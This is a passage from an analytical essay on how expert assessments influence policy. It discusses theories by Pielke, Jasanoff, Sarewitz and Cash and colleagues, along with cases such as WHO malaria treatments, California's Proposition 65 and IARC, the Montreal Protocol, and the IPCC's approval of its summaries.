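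In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr., the political scientist who co-wrote the critique of NAPAP's missing assessments, suggests how advisers can avoid this problem. He distinguishes an advocate, who tries to narrow a decision maker's choice to one option, from an honest broker, who sets out the range of options and what each would do. Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts claim that the science requires the policy they prefer. In the whaling case, an honest broker would have described the risk to minke whales under a permanent ban, a small coastal hunt and a larger commercial one, and left the choice to governments.

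By this standard the Climate Working Group is an odd case. Its members had written openly about their views for years, but the public did not know that the group existed or that officials had asked it to write for a particular EPA decision. The EPA used the group's dissenting report as if it were a review of the evidence. The report would have been open advocacy if its cover had stated its sponsor and purpose.

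Pielke's advice suits some assessments better than others. The vaccine committee's job is to make recommendations, and a doctor with a newborn patient needs an answer more than a list of alternatives. Somebody also has to decide which options go on the list, and including one that the evidence has ruled out makes the choice worse. England's Lawton Review argued openly for its recommendations and still had influence, but ministers had asked what to do. The whaling scientists were asked how many whales hunters could take, and they also answered a question on which their own governments disagreed.

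### Who decides what counts as science?

Advisers can keep to science and leave policy to others only if they can tell the two apart. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argued in *The Fifth Branch* (1990) that people negotiate where the line between them falls. She studied the committees that advise American regulators and found that they usually deal with what she calls regulatory science rather than settled research. Regulatory science has to answer an agency's question by a deadline, often before anyone has done the ideal study, and then withstand a lawsuit.

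The evidence alone can't always settle such a question. In an invented example, a chemical gives tumours to 20 of 100 rats that receive 1,000 times the human dose. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, the risk to a person is 20% divided by 1,000, or 1 in 5,000, which means 10,000 tumours among 50 million exposed people. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold, there may be none. Testing the human dose directly would take an enormous number of rats, because even if the risk is proportional, 5,000 rats would develop only one extra tumour on average. The regulator has to assume one pattern or the other, and a sensible choice depends partly on whether it is worse to ban a safe chemical or to permit a dangerous one.

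Scientists on a committee can call a choice technical, and officials can call the same choice policy. Calling a decision "science" protects it from political attack, so both sides have an interest in where the line between science and policy falls. Jasanoff found that advice held up best when the two sides worked out that line together and then both defended it. With the whaling formula, for example, scientists did the calculations, but the commission had chosen how cautious the formula should be, including the 54% limit.

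The EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding supports Jasanoff's argument because the agency moved a question from science to law. In its final rule, the agency described the repeal as a matter of legal interpretation that made it "unnecessary and inappropriate" to resolve scientific questions (quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Regulatory Reset*). But Kranz, Jenks and Dewey (2026), in *Eliminating the Foundation*, point out that the rule still depends on the scientific conclusion that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to matter. In 2009 the EPA estimated that American road vehicles produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Scientists can measure that share, but whether it is large enough to regulate is a judgement. In 2026 the EPA reversed its 2009 judgement and presented the change as a matter of law.

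The negotiations Jasanoff describes worked because the participants could disagree and outsiders could examine the result. Her cases therefore don't support the conclusion critics sometimes draw from this theory, that any group of experts is as good as any other because all of them negotiate. Five people who already agreed and who worked in secret to another agency's deadline had little to negotiate.

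### Can more research end the argument?

In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, argues that research often prolongs political disputes because nature is so complicated that every side can find respectable evidence. Each discipline studies a different part of a problem, and people with different values find different parts important. A plant physiologist who measures carbon dioxide's effect on wheat growth and a nutritionist who measures its effect on wheat protein can reach different conclusions and both be right. More research gives both sides more to cite and can reveal new uncertainties. Sarewitz proposes arguing about values first, then using science to work out how to reach an agreed goal.

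Whaling fits this theory very well. In 2012 the Scientific Committee agreed on a new estimate of about 515,000 minke whales in the Antarctic, well below an earlier figure of about 720,000, but the dispute went on much as before. A government that objects to killing any whale has no reason to care which figure is right. NAPAP fits too, since both environmentalists and coal companies could quote its findings. Sarewitz would also expect the partisan gap in which studies American committees and think tanks cite.

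Sarewitz's argument fits the vaccine dispute only in part. Whether the government should recommend a COVID-19 vaccine for every child or leave the choice to parents depends on how people weigh protection against freedom, and on small risks that they may reasonably judge differently. But the dispute also includes a question of fact, which is whether the measles vaccine causes autism. Researchers in Denmark followed more than 650,000 children and found no higher rate of autism among those who had received the vaccine. That study and others like it settled the question for nearly all scientists but not for Kennedy, who spent years promoting a link between vaccines and autism. Sarewitz was right that research would not end the political argument, but that doesn't mean both sides had good science.

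The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway press this objection in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), showing that some scientific controversies are created deliberately. American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity to keep the link between smoking and cancer looking uncertain long after their own scientists had accepted it. In a 1969 memo, an executive at one company described doubt as "our product". Seitz, who later accused the IPCC, had run a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. In such a dispute, Sarewitz's advice to discuss values first may help whoever is paying for the doubt, because it treats a false claim as one side's legitimate perspective.

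Outsiders often struggle to tell whether a dispute is manufactured. Funding is a clue but not proof, since sponsors also pay for sound research and some people dissent without being paid. Curry and the other four may well believe everything they wrote. How dissenters treat contrary evidence is a better sign. If they answer it and change their claims when it proves them wrong, the dispute may be real. The Climate Working Group received nearly 350 public comments, including the rebuttals, and E&E News reported that the Energy Department would not say whether it planned to respond to them or publish a final version.

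Oreskes and Conway's cases also suggest that consensus reports have some value even when politicians ignore their advice, because the reports make false claims harder to defend. In September 2025, while the EPA was considering repealing the 2009 finding, the National Academies reported that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger. If the EPA had finalised its scientific argument, it would have had to persuade judges to prefer an unlawfully produced draft by five people to the academies, the IPCC and the 85 scientists who had reviewed the draft in detail. The agency still repealed the finding, but on legal grounds alone. That choice is fairly good evidence that the accumulated assessments had made the scientific argument too hard to defend, although the legal argument would have appealed to the agency anyway because it could bind future administrations.

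## Do salience, credibility and legitimacy explain which reports matter?

Some readers of the Climate Working Group's report thought it a fair challenge, while others thought it worthless. The most widely used theory of why assessments matter starts from such differences. David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and their colleagues developed it in the early 2000s from case studies of environmental assessments. They argue that people act on a report only if they find it salient, credible and legitimate.

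### Judgements and thresholds

Cash and colleagues explain why there are three attributes by imagining one scientist advising one official. The scientist mainly has to find out what the official needs to know, which is the problem of salience. If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the official has to decide whom to believe, so credibility also matters. If the advice also goes to a second official with different interests, both officials will want to know whether the scientists treated them fairly. Legitimacy therefore matters most for reports with several audiences that distrust one another.

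Each user judges a report's salience, credibility and legitimacy for themselves. When a state's geological survey studies an aquifer, state officials may trust the result because the survey employs the state's best geologists and their work has been reviewed by other scientists. Farmers who pump the water may reply that those geologists don't know the conditions on their land. A plan that divides the water across the whole state is relevant to the officials but may contain nothing about a particular farmer's district. The officials may also think the state is entitled to set the rules because it owns the water, while landowners object that nobody consulted them.

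Few users can check a report's science themselves. Cash and colleagues say that users instead judge its credibility by who took part, whether interest groups could sway the result and whether the organisation has been right before. Users are also more willing to trust a report that other people already trust. The choice of authors can therefore affect what people think of a report before it is written.

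The theory's boldest claim is that users will ignore or resist a report if they judge it to fall below some minimum on any of the three attributes, however well it does on the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed for lack of salience. The founders of the IPCC gave priority to credibility, and participants from developing countries soon began to question why so few scientists from such countries were involved. The minimum varies between issues and can change as an issue develops, and Cash and colleagues do not try to say where it lies.

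### Why raising one judgement can lower another

If officials help choose the questions, a report is more likely to answer something they need to know, but outsiders may suspect that politics has shaped the science. Keeping officials away has the opposite effects. Inviting more groups can make the process look fairer, but it can also change the subject so much that the original audience loses interest. Relevance, credibility and fairness don't always conflict, though. Farmers invited to join a study to make it fairer may also bring measurements that make it more accurate.

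A hypothetical fisheries panel shows how one choice can affect two audiences differently. Two governments share a fishing ground. One has a fleet of large ships that catch tuna in the open ocean, and the other governs an island state where people fish near the reefs in small boats. A treaty secretariat has to pick 20 scientists to advise both governments on catch limits, and it picks the most cited. Nearly all study the open ocean, and none comes from the island state.

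The government with the fleet recognises the scientists' names, sees several of its own professors among them and expects answers about the fish its ships catch. The island government accepts that the scientists are distinguished but doubts that they know the reefs. It expects to learn little about small boats, and it resents having no scientist of its own on the panel. Suppose each government scores the panel from 0 to 10 on salience, credibility and legitimacy, and ignores the report if any score is below 5. The table compares this panel with two alternatives.

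| Panel | Attribute | Government with the fleet | Island government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 most cited scientists | Salience | 7 | 4 |
| | Credibility | 9 | 6 |
| | Legitimacy | 8 | 3 |
| 14 most cited and 6 reef specialists | Salience | 6 | 6 |
| | Credibility | 8 | 7 |
| | Legitimacy | 7 | 6 |
| 10 members appointed by each government | Salience | 7 | 7 |
| | Credibility | 4 | 5 |
| | Legitimacy | 7 | 8 |

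Only the mixed panel produces a report that both governments will use, even though the government with the fleet gives it lower scores than the first panel on all three counts. Total scores would be a poor guide, because the island government gives its highest total to the panel of government appointees. The other government ignores that panel's report because it suspects that the appointees are there to defend national positions. The government with the fleet might instead rate the mixed panel as more credible than the first if the reef specialists brought catch records that exposed an error in the tuna estimates.

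An organiser can sometimes avoid the trade-off between credibility, salience and legitimacy by pursuing them at different stages. The US National Assessment of climate change began with regional groups that helped to decide what to study, which made the work more salient and legitimate. Experts then did most of the analysis themselves, to protect its credibility.

Some trade-offs would exist even if nobody suspected anyone of bias. *From regional climate models to usable information* (Jebeile, 2024) examines the climate scenarios that Swiss scientists published in 2018. A water manager needs projections for one valley, but the European simulations behind the scenarios use a grid of 12 km squares, which is too coarse for the Alps. The Swiss team produced figures for a 2 km grid by comparing past simulations with local measurements and correcting for the difference. This assumes that the relationship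 between simulations and measurements will stay the same. To turn projected rainfall into a projection of soil drought, scientists also have to allow for evaporation.

Each of these steps makes the result more useful to the water manager but also more uncertain. Jebeile concludes that salience and credibility unavoidably compete in this kind of work, but that modellers can make it more legitimate without making it less credible. If so, consulting more widely harms credibility less than Cash and colleagues feared, at least for climate models.

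### Close ties, boundary work and learning

The theory's proponents say that three features of an assessment's organisation affect how well it handles these trade-offs: how closely it is tied to a particular user, how it manages the boundary between experts and decision makers, and how it provides for learning.

Close ties between a panel and the user of its report help with salience, because the user can say what it needs and when. They also give others reason to suspect that the user chose the answer. A panel that serves many governments looks more independent, but it can't fit its work to any one government's timetable.

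Boundary work here means the arrangements by which experts and decision makers exchange questions and findings while keeping their roles distinct. It is supposed to provide the benefits of a close tie without the suspicion such a tie can raise. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn had used the phrase differently in 1983, for the ways scientists contrast their work with other activities to protect its public standing.

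Cash and colleagues' most detailed example comes from the High Plains Aquifer, the underground water that supplies farms across much of the central United States. In southwest Nebraska, the manager of a local water district and a county agricultural adviser act as go-betweens in a collaboration that began in the 1970s. Farmers and state officials choose the questions, such as how quickly the water would run down if the district capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal geologists build the computer models and have other scientists review them. University researchers add the economics, and the district's technicians measure the wells.

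Contracts set out each group's responsibilities, and the go-betweens answer to both sides. The water manager is accountable to local voters and state agencies, and the agricultural adviser is accountable to the university and a county committee. A go-between who served only the scientists or only the farmers would soon be in trouble with the other group.

Several water districts in Texas lie over the same aquifer but had no such go-betweens. By the late 1990s their managers were ready to limit pumping, but they had no model they could use to convince local people or to find out which limits would work. The comparison suggests that go-betweens help get useful models built, but it does not show that the models saved water. Texas law also gave landowners a stronger claim to the water under their land than Nebraska law did, so Texas managers would have had a harder case to make even with go-betweens.

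Organisers rarely get the balance right at the start, so it matters that they can learn and adjust. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, founded in 1994, forecasts how El Niño will affect Hawaii, Guam and other islands. Its staff meet regularly with water managers, farmers, fishing companies and emergency officials, who supply local data on rain and rivers and explain what they need to know. The forecasters then adjust their work. Users can compare each forecast with the weather that follows, and they can stop cooperating if the forecasts don't help. Southern Africa had no equivalent body. An institute based in New York had begun to play part of this role there but struggled as a foreign organisation.

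Much of this evidence comes from the researchers who proposed the theory. They chose which cases to compare, and they knew how each case had turned out before they looked for the three attributes.

### Fifteen ecosystem projects

Stephen Posner, Emily McKenzie and Taylor Ricketts tested the theory statistically in 2016. They compared 15 projects from around the world in which researchers had estimated what nature provides for people, such as clean water or protection from floods, to inform planning. All the projects used the same software, InVEST, and belonged to the Natural Capital Project, a conservation partnership. According to *The secret of scholars who impact policy* (2016), a news release about the study, the team surveyed decision makers and had experts review the cases, which varied in impact. The team also looked at the emails, phone calls and meetings between researchers and officials.

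Legitimacy was associated with impact more often than salience or credibility, and credibility was not a significant predictor. In *The impact of ecosystem services knowledge on decisions*, Posner (2015) had already identified legitimacy as an important determinant of impact. When Posner and Ricketts later presented the work to other scientists, the University of Vermont concluded that environmental researchers can best increase their influence on policy by consulting widely. Posner explained that consultation made the research seem more legitimate to decision makers.

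A sample of 15 is too small to support such a confident conclusion. At that size, a correlation (where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one) has to reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation between credibility and impact were 0.5, which would be strong for a study of politics, a sample this small would fail to detect it about half the time. The lack of a significant result for credibility is therefore weak evidence that credibility doesn't matter.

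It is just as hard to show that legitimacy matters more. Suppose a study of 15 cases found that legitimacy had a correlation of 0.6 with impact and credibility had one of 0.3 (these are invented figures). Only the first would be statistically significant, but the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.1 to 0.85 for legitimacy and from about −0.25 to 0.7 for credibility, so the true order could easily be the reverse. Using several measures of impact adds to the problem because it takes more tests. Comparing three attributes with three measures takes nine, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result by luck.

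The shared software makes the comparison fairer, because it rules out a better tool as the reason some projects succeeded. But it probably also made the projects similar in credibility, and something that hardly varies can't explain why outcomes differ. If every project had passed the minimum for credibility, the theory would predict that more of it would make little difference. The study suggests that, among projects with similar science, those that officials regarded as fair tended to have more impact. It gives researchers no reason to spend less on their science.

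Even that association could run the other way. Officials who already want to protect a wetland have good reason to attend meetings about it and to speak well of the process afterwards. Having experts review the cases reduces the risk that officials' satisfaction inflated both ratings, but it doesn't show which came first. McKenzie worked for the Natural Capital Project, so she knew the cases well but was not a disinterested judge of them.

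A review, *Uncertainties in ecosystem services assessments*, also found that assessments involving stakeholders were significantly more likely to have a documented use. But *Institutional challenges in putting ecosystem service knowledge* (2017) examined 22 cases in Europe and Latin America, and none reported that the research had decided between policy options. In most cases, people had learned to think about the problem differently after working closely with researchers. Competing interests and political agendas were among the obstacles to further use. Consultation may therefore increase conceptual use more than it influences particular decisions.

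### Two malaria treatments

Interviews can show how people reach these judgements, which a correlation cannot. *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough* (D'Souza and Parkhurst, 2018) compares how the World Health Organization (WHO) dealt with two ways of preventing malaria, based on interviews with 29 researchers, funders, WHO staff and members of WHO's advisory committees. Both methods give children malaria drugs whether or not they are ill. Babies get the infant treatment at their routine vaccinations, and children under five get the seasonal treatment once a month during the malaria season.

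In 2001 a trial in Tanzania found that the infant treatment cut episodes of malaria by 59%. Its supporters formed a consortium, with money from the Gates Foundation, and planned to have enough evidence for a WHO recommendation by the end of 2005. WHO's expert group supported the treatment in October 2006 but withdrew its support a year later, after new trials reported severe adverse reactions. The foundation, impatient with the delays, commissioned a separate review from the US Institute of Medicine. Several interviewees thought this irritated WHO or even undermined it. The expert group endorsed the treatment in 2009.

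In the first trial of the seasonal treatment, reported in 2006 from Senegal, the treatment prevented 86% of malaria episodes. The researchers formed no official consortium. In 2008 they met WHO staff and managers of national malaria programmes to find out what a decision would depend on, and several large studies followed. The expert group approved the treatment unanimously at one meeting in 2011. A new advisory committee with clear terms of reference then reviewed it, and WHO recommended it in March 2012.

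Many interviewees preferred the second process because they considered it fairer and more open. They had come to see the infant consortium as a group of advocates, and for some of them this loss of legitimacy also made its science less credible. One said that people who suspected the consortium of selling something reasoned that "surely their data is biased". These people wondered in particular whether the trials had been set up well enough to detect adverse reactions.

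However, the seasonal treatment also worked better. Across all the trials, it prevented about 75% of malaria episodes, while the infant treatment prevented about 30%. Researchers had tested the infant treatment across sub-Saharan Africa, including places where malaria was becoming resistant to the drug. The seasonal trials took place in a narrow band of West Africa, where malaria follows the rains and where governments would use the treatment, so their results were more consistent and more salient. An adviser who cared only about the number of cases prevented would have found the seasonal treatment easier to recommend.

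WHO eventually recommended both, so the comparison can't show that legitimacy changed its decision. At most, distrust delayed the infant treatment, and the reports of adverse reactions would have justified some delay even if everyone had trusted the consortium.

The interviews are more informative about boundary work. A WHO employee had joined the infant consortium, and many interviewees later called this a conflict of interest because WHO was going to judge the consortium's evidence. WHO staff also worked closely with the seasonal researchers but stayed outside the research team, and people saw them as a helpful partner. One interviewee thought the two sides needed "some separation" but not a firewall, which is close to what Cash and colleagues recommend. But the interviews took place in 2014 and 2015, when everyone knew which process had gone smoothly, so hindsight may have made closeness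 to WHO look improper in one case and helpful in the other.

### Objections and replies

Heink and colleagues argued in 2015 that the three terms are vague, overlap and are hard to measure. The fisheries panel shows the overlap. Leaving out reef specialists could weaken the evidence, leave the island's main question unanswered and treat its people unfairly. An observer could blame the resulting failure on credibility, salience or legitimacy, and the theory gives no way to tell which explanation is right.

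Writers also define credibility differently. For Cash and colleagues it depends on what a user believes, while Jebeile treats it as something closer to reliability, which depends on the science. A detailed map of one Swiss valley may well convince a water manager more than a coarse map of Europe, even though its figures are less certain. The detailed map is then more credible under the first definition but less credible under the second, so two researchers could study it and disagree about whether there was a trade-off.

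One reply is that Cash and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, describing the attributes as "not mutually exclusive", and that a checklist can be useful even if a fault belongs under two headings. Researchers can also measure perceptions if they define them carefully, as McFadgen and Huitema did in their survey of Dutch climate projects. But overlap is a bigger problem for a statistical test than for a checklist. If people who find a report fair usually also find it believable, a sample of 15 cases is unlikely to separate the effects of the two.

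Another objection is that these are the wrong qualities. Dunn and Laing reported in 2017 that policymakers described useful research as applicable, comprehensive, timely and accessible, rather than salient, credible and legitimate. Salience, as Cash and colleagues define it, already covers at least two of these, applicability and timing. Accessibility is a more serious omission, since an official may consider a 900-page report relevant, sound and fair but never finish reading it. Jebeile extends salience to include whether users can understand the information without extra effort. That is sensible, but the theory becomes very hard to refute if its defenders can widen a term whenever somebody names a missing quality.

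Some explanations of a report's success do not fit under salience, credibility or legitimacy, even broadly defined. Rose and colleagues' interviewees mentioned the rigour of the science in England's Lawton Review, which falls under credibility, but they also mentioned a favourable policy window. A report published during such a window will seem more salient, but Lawton's panel did not create the window.

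Hindsight is also a problem for both Posner's survey and the malaria interviews. A minister who adopted a report has reason to remember it as relevant and fair, while one who rejected it will more easily recall its faults. The attributes would then appear to explain success even if they were partly a result of it. Researchers could address this by asking users for their judgements while the decision is still open.

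Cash returned to the theory with the economist Patricio Belloy in *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (2020). They asked whether it was still useful under four newer pressures: links between local and global problems, demands for equity, digital technology and "post-truth" politics. They concluded that it still seemed useful, but called their exploration tentative.

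In comments the journal published, one reviewer warned that readers could take the paper as an "uncritical reconfirmation of an existing framework". The reviewer also pointed out that good cooperation between experts and users often fails because of decisions by more powerful people elsewhere in government, a problem the three attributes do not cover. Cash and Belloy agreed with both criticisms and added material on each. They had also proposed that stronger institutional links between local and global levels would make knowledge more salient, credible and legitimate, and that people would then act on it more often. When another reviewer asked how to test this, Cash and Belloy suggested comparative case studies. Their suggestion answers the charge that the theory cannot be tested, but it does not provide evidence that the theory is correct.

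### What the theory predicts and what it only describes

The theory makes its clearest predictions about failure. If the attributes are necessary, people will not act on a report that they consider irrelevant, unbelievable or unfair. Better science will not change the response of users who reject a report as unfair, but adding members from an excluded group should make that group more willing to use the findings, even if the findings stay the same. A good test of these predictions would be to look for people who acted on a report although they thought its process was unfair. Posner's study examined whether impact tends to rise with legitimacy, which could be true even if there were many such people.

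How a report is used matters too, because an official who wants it only to justify a decision may not need to believe it. The EPA's use of the Climate Working Group's report looks like an example. A defender of the theory could reply that the EPA's leaders did find the report credible, or that citing it doesn't mean it influenced the decision. Either reply might be right, so the case can't count against the theory unless somebody specifies beforehand which audience, kind of use and minimum score they mean.

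The theory is much weaker at predicting success, because necessary conditions may not be sufficient. US cities did not adopt most of the messages they had tested on their own residents, and none of the three attributes covers commercial interests like DuPont's in selling substitutes for CFCs.

For most past cases, the theory is more useful for describing what went wrong than for predicting it. Somebody planning an assessment can still use it to ask the main users at the start what they need to know, whose work they would trust, and who has to be on the panel for them to consider it fair. If the organisers kept the answers, researchers could later compare them with what those users did, instead of relying on anyone's memory of whether a report had seemed fair before it succeeded.

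## What rules tie a report to a decision?

People who find a report irrelevant or unfair can normally ignore it. A legal link is a rule that limits this freedom by requiring a decision maker to act on an expert report, respond to it, or schedule a decision around it. Under the strongest rules, an expert finding triggers a legal duty and officials have no choice. Weaker rules require governments to review a policy by a fixed date, give reasons for rejecting advice, or merely agree on a report's wording.

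### Automatic effect: cancer findings in California

In 1986 California voters passed Proposition 65, which requires the state to list chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical. The list contains around 900 chemicals, according to Courthouse News.

*How chemicals are added to the Proposition 65 list*, a page by OEHHA, the California agency that keeps the list, describes four ways to add a chemical. One is a vote by a committee of the state's own experts. Under another, the state must add the chemical. The law requires the list to include, "at a minimum", the chemicals identified in a section of the state's Labor Code, and that section refers to substances that the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) has listed as human or animal carcinogens. IARC is the World Health Organization's cancer agency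 and is based in France.

Under the *California Code of Regulations*, the state must give 45 days' notice and invite comments before it lists a chemical based on an IARC classification. But people may comment only on whether the classification meets the legal test for listing, and the agency "shall not consider" comments on IARC's science. A company that thinks IARC made a mistake can't dispute it with California's regulators, so it has to influence IARC or go to court.

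IARC judges how strong the evidence is that a substance can cause cancer at some dose. It does not estimate how likely cancer is at the doses people usually receive. California partly fills this gap by excusing a business from the warning if the exposure would cause no more than one extra cancer per 100,000 people over a lifetime. But the business has to prove this, and private citizens can sue over missing warnings and keep a quarter of any penalty. Many businesses therefore prefer to print a warning.

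There is good evidence that a listing can change products. In January 2011 California listed 4-MEI, a by-product of making caramel colouring, through a similar route that relies on findings by US federal agencies. The following year Coca-Cola and PepsiCo asked their suppliers to make the colouring differently so that their drinks would not need a cancer warning. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, which was campaigning against the colouring, then tested cans of Coca-Cola and reported 4 micrograms of 4-MEI in one from California, 144 in one from Washington, DC, and 267 in one from Brazil. California's law is by far the most likely reason for the difference. It is much less clear that the change prevented any cancers, because US food regulators saw no danger in the original amounts.

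Companies have also tried to weaken the automatic trigger. California once proposed to list styrene and vinyl acetate because IARC had placed them in Group 2B, its category for substances that are "possibly" carcinogenic, and an industry group sued. In *Styrene v. Ofc. of Environ. Health Hazard* (2012), a state appeals court held that a 2B classification was not enough by itself, because IARC can make one without sufficient evidence in either humans or animals. The state agency, OEHHA, then wrote this limit into its rules, according to its *Supplemental Final Statement of Reasons*. The ruling only delayed the listing of styrene, which California added in 2016 on the basis of a US federal assessment.

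The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate was much bigger. In March 2015 IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The EPA thinks it is not likely to cause cancer, and ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* notes that no other intergovernmental health agency had reached IARC's conclusion. California still listed glyphosate in 2017 because the law required it.

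Monsanto, which sold glyphosate as Roundup, first argued in state court that California had handed lawmaking to an unelected foreign body by tying its law to IARC's findings. It lost because the voters had made the basic policy choice themselves and could rely on IARC to apply it.

The company did better in federal court, where it challenged the warning alongside farm groups, including the national associations of wheat and corn growers (DTN, *Court Blocks Calif. Glyphosate Warning*, 2023). They argued that forcing them to make a misleading statement violated their right to free speech. A district judge permanently barred California from enforcing the warning, and in November 2023 an appeals court upheld the order by two votes to one, according to Sidley's *Regulatory Litigation Update* (2023). The majority objected to a compulsory warning about a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body".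 Glyphosate stayed on the list, where the automatic link had put it, but the state could not require the warning that would have affected sales.

Companies and politicians put pressure on IARC too. Documents from later lawsuits show that Monsanto planned to "orchestrate outcry" over the classification before IARC had announced it, and Republicans in Congress questioned American funding for the agency. On the other side, a scientist who had advised the IARC panel without a vote soon became a paid consultant to lawyers preparing cancer claims. But Proposition 65 was only one reason to fight over IARC's finding. Monsanto also needed Europe to renew glyphosate's licence, and its later owner, Bayer, agreed to pay about $10 billion to settle claims from people who blamed Roundup for their cancer.

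### Reviews on a fixed schedule

The Montreal Protocol obliges governments to ask for expert findings and to review their controls in light of them, but no finding becomes law automatically. The clause reproduced in UNEP's *Article 6* requires a review in 1990 and at least every four years after that, based on scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Governments must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report.

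After a review, governments are free to change nothing, but another article of the treaty makes change easier. They can deepen cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers by making an "adjustment". They try to agree unanimously, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The adjustment takes effect about six months after members receive formal notice. It binds every member, including those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. Adding a new chemical is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

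The Montreal Protocol's schedule makes it harder to use research as an excuse for delay, as opponents of acid rain controls did in the United States. Under the protocol, opponents can dispute the panels' findings but can't keep the subject off the agenda.

There is little direct evidence that the schedule caused the treaty's success. Governments had their first assessments in 1989, earlier than the treaty required, because many of them already wanted to act. The schedule may have mattered more after the ozone layer dropped out of the news. In 2007, a year after a round of assessments, governments brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many of the original chemicals. But several governments wanted to get rid of HCFCs because they also warm the climate.

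### A duty to respond

Other laws let decision makers reject advice but require them to respond to it. Britain's Climate Change Committee, the accident investigators of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the US Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee all have a right to a response:

| Adviser | Who must respond | When | What the response must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change Committee | UK government | By 15 October, after the committee's June progress report | A response to the points in the report |
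| NTSB | US transport secretary | Within 90 days | Whether the department will adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable or reasons |
| Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee | EPA | When it proposes an air quality standard | Reasons for any important difference from the committee's advice |

Ministers must also get the Climate Change Committee's advice before they set a carbon budget, which is a legal limit on Britain's emissions over five years. If they choose a different level from the one the committee recommends, they must publish their reasons. Ministers followed the committee's advice on the level of each of the first six budgets, the last of which they set in 2021. But they set each budget years in advance, so their successors would have to meet most of the limits. Governments have been slower to adopt the policies needed to meet them. In July 2024,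 after about 15 years of annual reports and responses, the committee judged that credible plans covered only a third of the cuts Britain needed for its 2030 target.

The NTSB has put the long-run acceptance rate for its recommendations at about 80%. That figure is not comparable with the 56% that Tama found for commissions set up after a crisis. The NTSB mostly proposes narrow technical changes after an accident, and it decides for itself whether a response is acceptable. Tama also stopped counting after two years, while NTSB recommendations can stay open for much longer. After a head-on collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board first called for systems that stop trains automatically. Congress required them in 2008, soon after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

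The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the 90-day rule affects acceptance. Many NTSB recommendations go to airlines, manufacturers and states, which have no such duty to reply. Researchers could estimate the rule's effect by comparing similar recommendations sent to recipients who have that duty and recipients who don't.

The evidence is better for the EPA's duty, because courts enforce it. In 2006 the clean air committee recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre for fine particles, which penetrate deep into the lungs. The EPA kept the existing limit of 15. In 2009 a federal appeals court sent the decision back because the agency had not adequately explained why 15 would protect public health. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012. A new president had taken office by then, so the agency might have tightened the limit anyway, but the ruling meant it could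 not leave the old decision in place without a better explanation.

The EPA won a similar case about ground-level ozone, a harmful part of smog. The committee had recommended a limit of 60 to 70 parts per billion, and in 2008 the agency chose 75. In 2013 judges upheld this health limit, partly because the committee had not made clear whether its range was a scientific finding or a judgement about how cautious to be. The EPA has more freedom to reject a judgement about caution than a scientific finding. Experts and officials negotiate the line between science and policy, as Jasanoff points out, and where they draw it affects how good the agency's reasons must be in court.

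### Government approval of IPCC summaries

Government approval is the weakest rule tying a report to a decision, because it requires governments to agree on a description of climate change but not to act on it. Drafts of an IPCC report go through three rounds of review, the last by governments alone, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). Governments then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The full report, which can run to thousands of pages, does not go through line-by-line approval.

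De Pryck describes the meetings in *Governmental Approval*, based partly on observing them between 2014 and 2022. Delegates and scientists usually meet for a week and discuss one sentence or figure at a time. If nobody objects, the sentence stands. If a few delegations object, they form a "huddle" with the authors at the back of the room or in the corridor. If many object, the dispute moves to a separate meeting with one chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The authors check that each change is consistent with the full report, and governments can't normally change a statement without the authors' consent. When nobody can find acceptable wording, the IPCC can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or governments can agree to delete the passage.

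Approval usually makes the text longer. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts and final versions of eight summaries and found that all had grown, by 17 to 53%. They counted 886 changes in a summary on the impacts of climate change. Its writers made 598 of these before the approval meeting, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. The 288 changes made at the meeting were more often about relevance to policy. Some of the researchers had helped to produce that summary, so they were classifying changes to their own work.

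Governments can remove important material even while a summary gets longer. In the 2014 summary on cutting emissions, the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. The summary also lost figures showing emissions by region or income group, which negotiators could have used to argue about who should cut most under the coming Paris Agreement. Resources' *The Final Stage of IPCC AR5*, a participant's account, says the authors did not resubmit the deleted material when governments met later that year to approve an overall summary, because the authors saw no point in trying. It describes this as a form of self-censorship.

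Governments' objections can also fail. *Changing climate change* recounts that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected in 2013 to a finding that warming depends on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have emitted. The finding implies that the world has a limited "carbon budget". Delegates left it until the end of the meeting, but Mach and colleagues found that the passage on cumulative emissions grew from 145 words to 275.

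The wording of a report can matter in negotiations. Hai (2025) reports in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* that countries producing fossil fuels got references to phasing them out removed during approval of the IPCC's sixth assessment. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over that year's UN climate conference, claimed there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out. A spokesperson said it was "quoting the science". The summary still reported steep falls in the use of coal, oil and gas in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, so the deletion removed a useful phrase but not the evidence.

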